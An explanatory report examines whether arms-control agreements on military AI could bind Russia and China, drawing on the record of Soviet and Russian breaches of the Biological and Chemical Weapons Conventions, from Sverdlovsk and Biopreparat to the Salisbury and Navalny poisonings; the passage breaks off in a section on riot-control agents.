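# Can arms-control treaties constrain Chinese and Russian military AI? The record on chemical and biological weapons, verification, and the case for American restraint

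## What is the argument from past treaty violations?

In arms control, rival states limit their own weapons, or how they use them, to make war less likely or less destructive. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, two of the best-known arms-control treaties, each ban a whole class of weapon. Russia, China and the United States belong to both. The US government accuses Russia of breaking both treaties and has weaker doubts about China's compliance.

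Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence, and some diplomats, campaigners and researchers want agreements to limit it, though no treaty on military AI exists yet. Critics often reply that Russia and China signed the biological and chemical weapons treaties and cheated, so they would cheat on AI too, and the United States would be the only one keeping the rules. The strength of that argument depends on what "military AI" means, what the older treaties require, and how sure anyone is that a state broke them.

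### Four kinds of military AI

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. A limit on them could ban certain weapons outright, or require that a person make the decision to use force or be able to stop it.

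With decision software, people still decide whether to fire. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that defence contractors sell command systems that assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a program that recommends a target for an officer to approve. A treaty would have to regulate how officers use the program, for instance how long they must review a target before approving it.

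AI in nuclear command covers early warning, communications and, at the extreme, the launch decision. JADC2, the American programme to link sensors and commanders across all the services, includes work on nuclear command and communications. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement would need few signatures. It would most likely be a promise that a human will always authorise a launch, which outsiders could not easily check.

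Armed forces also adapt large general models that private companies train. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and xAI both agreed in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use their models, after the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic collapsed. A treaty could limit what soldiers do with these models, or it could limit the computing power that companies use to train them. Because the models also do civilian work, limiting computing power would significantly affect the ordinary economy.

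### What the two conventions require

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) overview *Biological Weapons Convention* calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and counts 189 member states. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that protective or peaceful work cannot justify, and to destroy any such weapons they hold or turn them to peaceful use. The ban depends on purpose, so a vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a pathogen that would be a breach in a weapons plant. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but Russia and China each hold a veto there. Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly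 forms about their laboratories, called confidence-building measures, but nobody inspects what the forms describe, and many members send none. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) counts just over 110 submissions in 2024, when the convention had 186 members.

The CWC is a much more elaborate treaty. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and it obliges members to destroy their stocks and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a standing body in The Hague, carries it out with about 500 staff, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Each new member has 30 days to declare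 its weapons and relevant industry, and OPCW inspectors then visit the declared sites. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest controls on the first. It also allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, which the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* presents as unique to this treaty. Any member that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise visit "any time, anywhere", and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

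### Promises and findings

Both conventions are treaties, which bind their members in international law. A political commitment is a public promise between states without that legal force. A US president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty, but political commitments may need no Senate action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. The BWC's ban on weapons is law, but the yearly forms its members submit are only a political commitment, so a state that skips them breaks a promise but not the treaty. Unilateral restraint requires nothing of other states. President Nixon's government gave up its offensive biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, three years before the BWC opened for signature.

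The U.S. Department of State also grades its accusations. It uses "violation" when it has determined that a state's act or omission is contrary to a treaty, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to believe a state may have broken one but the facts or the law remain uncertain. (For political commitments it replaces "compliance" with "adherence".) In the 2025 edition, the department finds Russia in violation of the BWC and says China's past toxin research "raises concerns". It reports separately to the Senate on chemical weapons, using different wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, for 2024 the department certified that Russia was in non-compliance and stated that it "cannot certify" China's compliance, which is not an accusation of a specific breach.

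All of these are one government's judgements, and part of the evidence is in secret annexes. The OPCW, an international body, concluded in 2023 that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe Syria had used chemical weapons in 2018. The BWC has no comparable organisation.

### The argument and the people who make it

Put in order, the argument from past violations has five steps:

1. Russia and China broke the treaties on chemical and biological weapons.
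2. AI is more useful in war than those weapons are, and harder to check.
3. So Russia and China would break a treaty on military AI.
4. The United States would keep it.
5. So a treaty, or American restraint without one, would only weaken the United States.

The argument depends heavily on step 2. A state that gives up a weapon of little use loses little when its rival cheats. But if AI decides battles, a state that gave it up could lose a war to a rival that cheated.

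Hardly anyone publishes the argument in exactly this form, and its advocates disagree about why states cheat. The closest match is *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, shortly before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Its main example is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, and the states that complied were caught unawares. South Africa and Iraq also cheated. R Street blames the difficulty of detection more than the character of any government, and it sees the same difficulty in AI, where a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look just like one that broke it. It still favours talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels with Beijing, but opposes a binding agreement.

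Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, make a harsher argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They think Beijing wants an AI agreement because it "intends to cheat". They expect that American courts and agencies would enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced them in China. As precedents, they cite German evasion of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements and Chinese behaviour under trade deals. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools and to build AI as fast as it can.

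The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, reached part of this conclusion earlier. In 2021 it declined to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, writing that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. According to the Australian outlet Information Age, the commissioners also wrote in the draft that a ban would not even put political pressure on the states most likely to misuse such weapons. The suspicion crosses party lines. In May 2026 Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" on AI, and Senator James Lankford, a Republican, who wanted talks about some kind of international agreement.

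On the other side, Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, mainly by removing nuclear weapons that made both superpowers nervous. But they think that diplomats and inspectors are unprepared for AI and that the time for full agreements may not have come, though states could begin by exchanging information. Aaron Scher disagrees with R Street about the biological and chemical conventions. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he presents them as evidence that states know how to ban dangerous technologies, although he warns against treating an AI treaty as routine. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Douglas Shaw, Stephen Herzog and William Potter argue for acting early on the grounds that AI companies can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules.

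Campaigners against autonomous weapons argue first from the harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments at the CCW in March to strengthen a draft treaty on autonomous weapons, because machines struggle to tell civilians from combatants and it would be hard to hold an operator accountable for what the machines do. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said NSCAI's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races" (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*).

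### What evidence would bear on each step

Step 1 makes four claims, one for each country under each treaty, and the findings above differ among them. The best evidence would be a confession, an archive, or a laboratory result that an international body has confirmed. An intelligence assessment based on classified material is weaker evidence for anyone who cannot read that material, though it may well be right. The type of failing also matters, because a secret weapons programme is much better evidence than an incomplete form of how a state would treat a ban on something it badly wanted.

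On the military half of step 2, John Erath's *Time To Fund the OPCW* (2026) notes a general view that chemical weapons have "little military utility", but also that they have killed thousands of people since 1993. So low military value has not kept every government from using them. For AI, we would want evidence from battlefields and budgets for each of the four kinds separately, because an army may find a targeting program very useful but have no wish to automate a nuclear launch.

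Whether compliance can be checked is a technical question, and here too the answer may vary. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI offers no such physical signature of what a system will do. In 2021, NSCAI judged arms control of AI weapons to be "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its report, and wanted the government to fund research to make verification possible.

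However, bans on biological weapons are especially hard to verify. Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. He places the large computing clusters that train advanced models somewhere between a fermenter and a missile silo in how easy they are to verify, since thousands of chips need power, cooling and a building. If he is right, a limit on training could be easier to check than the BWC, and step 2 would fail for models trained on such clusters but still hold for decision software. Daley regards it as conjecture that inspectors could monitor a cluster without also learning a rival's secrets.

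Step 3 predicts future cheating from past cheating, so it depends on why the past cheating happened. If Moscow and Beijing cheat on whatever they sign, their record under nuclear and conventional arms treaties should show it. If they cheat when a weapon is valuable and detection is unlikely, the terms of an AI treaty matter a great deal. NSCAI's own advice fits the second explanation better. It expected Russian and Chinese promises on autonomous weapons to be empty, yet it recommended asking both states to pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify the pledge, but it might still improve stability, because no government has much reason to build a risky automatic launch system unless it fears that its rivals are building one.

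The obvious evidence for step 4 is the American compliance record, but the United States keeps that record itself. The U.S. Department of State reports that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. It can also point to federal rules that require private chemical companies above certain thresholds to file declarations and admit inspectors. Russia disputes the record. In 2010 its foreign ministry complained that American forces had destroyed some 5,000 old chemical munitions in Iraq without involving the OPCW, and since 2022 Moscow has accused Washington of breaching the BWC through laboratories in Ukraine. *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov was still complaining of unanswered questions in September 2026. The article adds that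 the UN said in March 2022 that it had no data showing a breach, and that the Security Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation that November. It also reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, published material in June 2026 about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. The BWC permits protective research, so the existence of laboratories does not show whether the United States breached it.

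A country that can leave a treaty when others cheat is also less trapped than step 5 implies, provided it notices the cheating in time. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, after years of accusing Russia of violating it, and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020. But R Street cites Japan, which quit the naval limits of the 1920s and built freely while the other signatories were left with fleets designed around the old rules.

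Step 5 still requires comparing what the United States would give up with what it would get. Critics see only what it gives up, because America abides by the terms while others fail to, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). Supporters point to gains that do not depend on perfect compliance, such as early warning of evasion and better knowledge of an opponent's forces. Restraint without a treaty brings no inspections, so its benefits would have to come from elsewhere. For example, NSCAI argued that a public American statement that machines will never authorise a nuclear launch could calm rivals who fear a surprise attack, and might lead them to say the same.

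## Did the Soviet Union and Russia break the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Soviet Union broke the BWC for as long as it was a member, and a Russian president later admitted it. Whether Russia still breaks it is harder to judge. The US government is certain that it does, but has published far less evidence about the present than historians have about the Soviet years. Russia denies this and accuses the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty themselves.

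### The programme behind Biopreparat

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928, according to slides on the programme's history from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Around the time Nixon ended the American programme, Soviet leaders decided to enlarge theirs. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes the result as a large effort driven by the period's new biotechnologies.

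In 1971 a group of scientists lobbied for the programme, writing to the Communist Party's Central Committee that molecular genetics could succeed where older methods had failed. CISSM thinks they mainly wanted money for their own research and the defence ministry was not very keen on the plan. But the Americans had just given up biological weapons, which gave Moscow a chance to get ahead. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975, declaring that it had no biological weapons.

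Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the programme. The civilian sites worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, or the ministries of health and agriculture. The Soviet arsenal included anthrax, plague, tularaemia and smallpox.

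Biopreparat's managers kept two cover stories. Most people heard that an institute did civilian research, and about 15% of the work really was civilian, partly to make the story believable. Some of the staff heard that the institute was studying defences against biological attack. Only a third group officially knew that the work was for weapons. At Vector, the virology institute in Siberia, that group had 30 members out of a staff of 4,200. (Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only an infant could have failed to guess.)

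Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence had helped to spread that idea by using double agents, until mid-1971, to feed Soviet intelligence the false story that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme after 1969. CISSM found no mention of the story in the available Politburo papers, so it may not have influenced the decision to cheat.

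### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. When reports reached the Western press early in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city. Some American allies criticised the agencies for this claim.

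*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) settled the question by working out where the victims had been. In 1988 Soviet doctors had come to the United States with a detailed account that blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat and said 79 of 96 patients had intestinal anthrax. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his later co-authors found it plausible but wanted more evidence. After years of requests, the team began work in the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993.

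Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the researchers used a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

Investigators knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably spent the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of them had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the city's southern limit. Three more lived in the strip, bringing the total to 60 of the 66.

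Five military reservists among the patients helped to date the release. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at an army base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. According to weather records from the city's airport, the wind on 2 April blew from the north, along the strip, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of the month gave a wind from that direction. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

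Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it, so it doesn't explain why the victims had all been in the path of the wind on a single day. Russian pathologists who did the autopsies also found that the victims had inhaled the spores.

However, the map could not show what Compound 19 was for. Officials there told Russian journalists that they had been developing a vaccine, which the BWC allows, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that the work at the site and the cause of the leak were still unknown. Their study proved, 15 years after the event, that the Soviet government's explanation was false, but the proof of a weapons programme came from people inside the programme.

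### Defectors and Kremlin papers

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. Moscow's response is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, kept the papers. Hoffman (2010) published translations of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

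In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation, and perhaps exchanging some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the idea the next day.

On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The Politburo member in charge of military industry then wrote Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes from it that Soviet officials were deceiving even their own president. CISSM, however, accuses Gorbachev himself of lying to Western leaders, but adds that by then he was losing control of the country and depended on the KGB for information.

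A few days later, James Baker, the US secretary of state, gave his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the programme during a sightseeing trip to Zagorsk, where the Soviet army had its virology institute. Shevardnadze said he would check. In August he told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in the autumn of 1992. He had earlier given a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, the organisation's draft reply to the Western protest. Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak happened because workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

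Defectors can be wrong or embellish their stories over time. CISSM accepts most of what the two defectors described but rejects Alibek's claims about germ warheads on intercontinental missiles, which he had not mentioned when American officials first questioned him. The Katayev papers are better evidence because the people who wrote them were trying to keep the programme secret and never expected outsiders to read them.

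### Yeltsin's admission and the visits of the 1990s

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As president of Russia, he acknowledged the programme early in 1992, under American pressure, and decreed its end on 11 April. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the epidemic. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) reported the admission as a final vindication of the American analysts who had blamed the army in 1980.

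Yeltsin's officials were much less forthcoming. The head of his disarmament committee publicly doubted that the anthrax had come from the military site. According to CISSM, Yeltsin promised to dismiss four officials linked to the old programme but never did.

In September 1992 the US, UK and Russian governments tried to settle the matter in a joint statement. Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its testing site, halved its military biological staff and cut research funding by 30%. It invited Western experts to help investigate the Leningrad institute that Pasechnik had run. Working groups were to arrange visits to military laboratories in all three countries.

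Western experts had already visited some Soviet sites in January 1991 and come away more suspicious. After the 1992 statement they went to several more, though the British government has given two different counts. In Hansard (1994), the British parliamentary record, a minister lists five non-military sites, visited in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994. In 1999 another minister told Parliament that there had been four, visited in October 1993 and January 1994. The public has never seen the results, because the agreement kept them confidential. CISSM reports that they confirmed what the British and American governments already believed.

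The visits never reached the military laboratories. Russian negotiators insisted on agreeing definitions and ground rules before anyone could enter a defence ministry site, saying that without such rules earlier visitors had made false accusations. They also demanded access to the American armed forces' overseas medical research units, which was awkward to refuse because the three governments had promised each other reciprocal visits. David Franz, an American participant, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that in October 1994 the two sides haggled at the foreign ministry in Moscow over how many laboratories each could see, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up.

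Franz thought the Western side was mistaken to press the Russians to confess, and that more scientists and fewer accusations would have helped both sides. CISSM mostly blames the Russian defence ministry and the officials who ran weapons development, because they reversed whatever the diplomats conceded. By 1996 Yeltsin had told President Clinton to stop raising the subject.

This is the most worrying part of the record for an AI treaty. A new leader wanted Western goodwill, had admitted the violation and had signed a document promising access, but he still could not or would not open his own army's laboratories.

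### The current American accusation

In its April 2025 compliance report, which covers 2024, the U.S. State Department assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program". It finds Russia in violation of both the BWC's ban on such weapons (Article I) and the duty to get rid of old ones (Article II). It says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce biological agents and use them for a range of military purposes. The department first accused the Soviet Union in 1984 and has made some version of this accusation against Russia since 1993.

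Some of the supporting evidence is public. Key military laboratories from the Soviet programme remain closed to outsiders. In its yearly forms, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research and has never mentioned the defence ministry's sites. A Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The defence ministry is spending millions of dollars to renovate the virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, the town that Baker and Shevardnadze visited. The institute is now called the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, adds that Russia is building a laboratory of the highest containment level at a military virology site where researchers have worked with Ebola, Marburg and smallpox.

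All this is good evidence of secrecy and capacity. But satellite photographs of a new building don't show what scientists do in it, and an army that only wanted vaccines might build the same laboratory. The claim that Russia now runs a weapons programme depends on intelligence the department does not publish. The US intelligence agencies supply the factual basis for the report, and the director of national intelligence has to concur in it.

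American accusations against Moscow have a mixed record. The United States was right about Sverdlovsk when allies doubted it. But in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", for war in Asia, and CISSM found that the Soviet programme had never produced such toxins. In 2013 CISSM's list of unresolved questions still included what the three main military laboratories had been doing since 1992.

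A death in Siberia in October 2026 showed how little outsiders can learn about Russian laboratories. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old who worked at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, died on 2 October of what officials called an unknown type of pneumonia, and the authorities quarantined about 200 people. The Korea Times' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026) found no public evidence for the rumour that she had dropped a test tube of live bacteria, which Russia's health watchdog rejected. According to Callaway's *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery*, officials later ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named a cause almost two weeks after her death. Even a proven laboratory accident would not have been evidence of weapons work, since plague occurs naturally in Siberia and scientists have to study it.

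### Russia's denial and the laboratories in Ukraine

Moscow says that its laboratories develop vaccines and protect the country from epidemics, and denies that they make biological weapons, the Greek edition of HuffPost (2026) reported after the Irkutsk death. Christopher Ford, a former US official, writes on his website, New Paradigms Forum, that Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that the programme ever existed. That denial would contradict both Yeltsin and the Kremlin's own papers.

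Russia, in turn, accuses laboratories in Ukraine of developing components of biological weapons with American money, which the Ukrainian government denies. The UN had no data to support the charge in 2022, and the Security Council rejected a commission of inquiry.

Moscow's wider complaint about American laboratories abroad began before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In a joint statement of October 2021, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Russian and Chinese foreign ministers expressed concern about more than 200 of them. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said there were over 300 and that their secrecy broke the BWC. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) noted that he offered no documented evidence.

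The charge then got help from Washington. On 12 June 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), which announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, some of them in Ukraine. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, accused earlier officials of hiding them. The release alleges risky research and poor oversight, and warns that a Russian attack could damage a Ukrainian laboratory that probably held dangerous pathogens, but it does not allege that anyone was making weapons. One of the pages released with it, ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), lists the contractors for a diagnostic laboratory in western Ukraine and its cost, about $1.9 million.

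A week later Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, called the American documents further evidence that Ukraine had violated the convention. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his reasoning in *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026). He said Ukraine's real health problems are rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis but its laboratories held cholera, tularaemia and brucellosis, and he took the mismatch as a sign of weapons work. But public health laboratories often study rare and dangerous diseases so that doctors can recognise them early. A list of the pathogens a laboratory holds cannot show what they are for, in Ukraine or at Russia's own institutes.

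Pandora Report dismisses the Gabbard release altogether, objecting that none of the material came from a finished intelligence assessment and that two of the four slides came directly from a Russian briefing. The newsletter is openly hostile to Gabbard, and Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence programme at George Mason, has written in defence of Ukraine's record. Still, the American documents mostly show who paid for the laboratories, which is not evidence of weapons work.

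Moscow has made a similar charge before. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of using germ weapons, and Central Committee papers from 1953 record that the accusation was a fraud. That does not prove the present charge false, but the evidence against Ukraine is much weaker than the evidence against the Soviet Union. No Ukrainian or American official has confessed to a weapons programme, and Russia has offered no internal papers like Katayev's that describe one.

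Ryabkov takes the lack of answers from the United States and Ukraine as a sign that they cannot dispute Russia's facts. An inquiry could test Russia's claims, but Kommersant points out that each investigation needs its own procedural decision, so the dispute does not automatically lead to one.

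## Has Russia broken the Chemical Weapons Convention?

Russia has almost certainly broken the CWC, and more than once. The evidence is more recent than that on its biological weapons, and more of it is public, because the OPCW works with a network of laboratories and can send a team to a member that asks for help. Russia denies all the charges. It has suggested that Britain staged one of the attacks, and accuses Ukraine of using poison gas.

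A laboratory can identify a poison, but showing who used it takes other evidence, such as witnesses, travel records or a supply chain. The OPCW has confirmed the substance in several of these cases but has never formally named Russia as the user. Its members would have to give it the task of assigning blame, as they did for Syria in 2018. The team they created blamed Syrian government forces and Islamic State for attacks there, according to IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), a digest from an Indian defence institute. Nobody has set up such a team for Russia, so the accusations come mainly from governments.

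### Salisbury and the death of Dawn Sturgess

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the centre of Salisbury, England. Skripal had been an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia had convicted him of treason, then pardoned him in 2010 and released him to Britain in a prisoner exchange. Both Skripals survived, as did Nick Bailey, a detective who also fell ill. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union or Russia developed.

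Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the chemical used in Salisbury. The OPCW's team took blood from the three patients, collected its own samples around the city and took portions of the British samples for comparison. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed the British identification and described the chemical as highly pure. The UK government told other members that four laboratories had detected the agent, and that its purity suggested a highly sophisticated laboratory had made it. The public summary did not name the chemical, but a classified report available to every member, including Russia, did. Neither the summary nor the tests behind it dealt with who had used the chemical.

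On 30 June Dawn Sturgess collapsed at the flat of her partner, Charlie Rowley, in Amesbury, about seven miles away. She died on 8 July. Rowley became very ill but survived. Police found a small bottle of Novichok in the flat, with packaging for a brand of perfume. Neither of them had any connection with the Skripals.

The OPCW sent another team, which observed the post-mortem and sampled the bottle. It found the same chemical as in Salisbury but could not tell whether the two came from the same batch. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) on Amesbury explains that the Salisbury samples had lain in the open and that nobody knew how Rowley had stored the bottle. British scientists, however, concluded that the batch was the same.

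The fullest account of who carried out the attack comes from a British public inquiry led by Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge, who heard 40 witnesses in public and took further evidence in secret. In *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, Hughes (2025) was "sure", a word he kept for facts proved beyond reasonable doubt, that two Russian agents travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov put the Novichok on Skripal's front door handle. They walked into the area around his house four times in two days and flew to Moscow on the evening of the attack. Hughes also held them responsible for leaving the bottle behind, and so for Sturgess's death.

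He was equally sure that someone at a very high level had authorised the attack and concluded that it would not have happened without President Putin's approval. This part of the case depends more on inference. Hughes reasoned that few people in Russia could get hold of Novichok, that a private act of revenge would have overturned a presidential pardon, and that Russian officials would not risk an international crisis without permission. Much of his evidence on how the Russian state works came from a senior British diplomat.

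Petrov and Boshirov told RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that they had visited Salisbury as tourists. Russian officials complained that Britain had refused them samples and access to the Skripals, and they suggested that Britain might have staged the attack to discredit Russia. Russia took no part in the inquiry, but Hughes considered its arguments and accepted a few of them, including that a British foreign secretary had exaggerated the threat in Putin's public remarks about traitors.

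However, the staging theory makes very little sense. The British authorities could not have known before the Saturday that the two men were going to Salisbury, so they would have had to choose Skripal as the victim and prepare the attack within hours. They would also have needed the men to return on the Sunday and walk past his house again. A government trying to frame Russia would have had no reason to abandon a bottle of nerve agent where a passer-by might pick it up.

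Hughes also mentions, but does not rely on, a report by Dutch military intelligence that it caught GRU officers near the OPCW's headquarters in April 2018 trying to hack into the organisation's computers. The OPCW was reviewing the British analysis at the time.

### The two Navalny cases

Alexei Navalny, a prominent Russian critic of Putin's government, became very ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The plane made an emergency landing in Omsk, where doctors treated him while he was in a coma, and his family then had him moved to a hospital in Berlin. On 2 September the German government announced that tests had found a Novichok nerve agent.

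Germany then asked the OPCW to investigate. According to the OPCW's report of 6 October, two laboratories confirmed that Navalny's samples contained a chemical that acts on the body like a nerve agent. It was apparently not one of the Novichoks that members had recently added to the convention's schedules, so it may have been a new Novichok. The attack was illegal either way, because the CWC, like the BWC, defines what it bans by purpose, and using any toxic chemical to poison someone breaks it.

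Two UN special rapporteurs, independent experts on unlawful killings and freedom of expression, investigated for four months and concluded that Russia was responsible for poisoning Navalny. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Russia had failed to investigate the case properly, but it did not decide who had poisoned him.

Russia told the court that tests on Navalny's samples from the Omsk hospital had found no toxic substance, and complained, as it had over Salisbury, that other countries would not let it check theirs. Hughes, who made no finding of his own about Navalny, pointed out that this leaves a sudden and very long illness unexplained. The OPCW's result makes the Russian account very hard to believe.

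Navalny recovered, but died in a Russian prison on 16 February 2024. Russia said he had died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from him. The Swedish government's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes it as a toxin from South American frogs that does not occur naturally in Russia, and says poisoning was "highly likely the cause of death". Toxins are poisons produced by living things, so both the Chemical and the Biological Weapons Conventions cover them. The five governments accuse Russia of breaching both.

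The chemical evidence is weaker here than in 2020. All of it comes from the accusing governments, whose statement did not explain how they had obtained the samples. They have informed the OPCW, but it has not announced any confirmation of the toxin. But it is much easier to connect a poisoning to the Russian state in this case. Navalny was a prisoner, so if somebody did poison him, it was almost certainly with the help or permission of his jailers. The accusation therefore depends mostly on whether the laboratories were right.

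In *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia's OPCW representative Vladimir Tarabrin accused Western countries of "inventing exotic versions of poisoning" but did not address the chemistry. He said one aim was to distract attention from a Russian intelligence claim that France and Britain planned to give Ukraine nuclear weapons.

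Britain itself is less certain about this case than about the others. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October 2026, states that Russia used Novichok against Navalny in 2020, but only that it "highly likely" used epibatidine in 2024. Britain also backed a plan for a network of laboratories to analyse biological toxins, so that the OPCW could do such tests itself in future.

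### Why police may use tear gas and soldiers may not

The chemical the OPCW has found in Ukraine is CS, a common tear gas. The CWC defines riot-control agents as unscheduled chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure ends. Members may use these agents for law enforcement, including against riots at home, but Article I, paragraph 5 prohibits using them "as a method of warfare".

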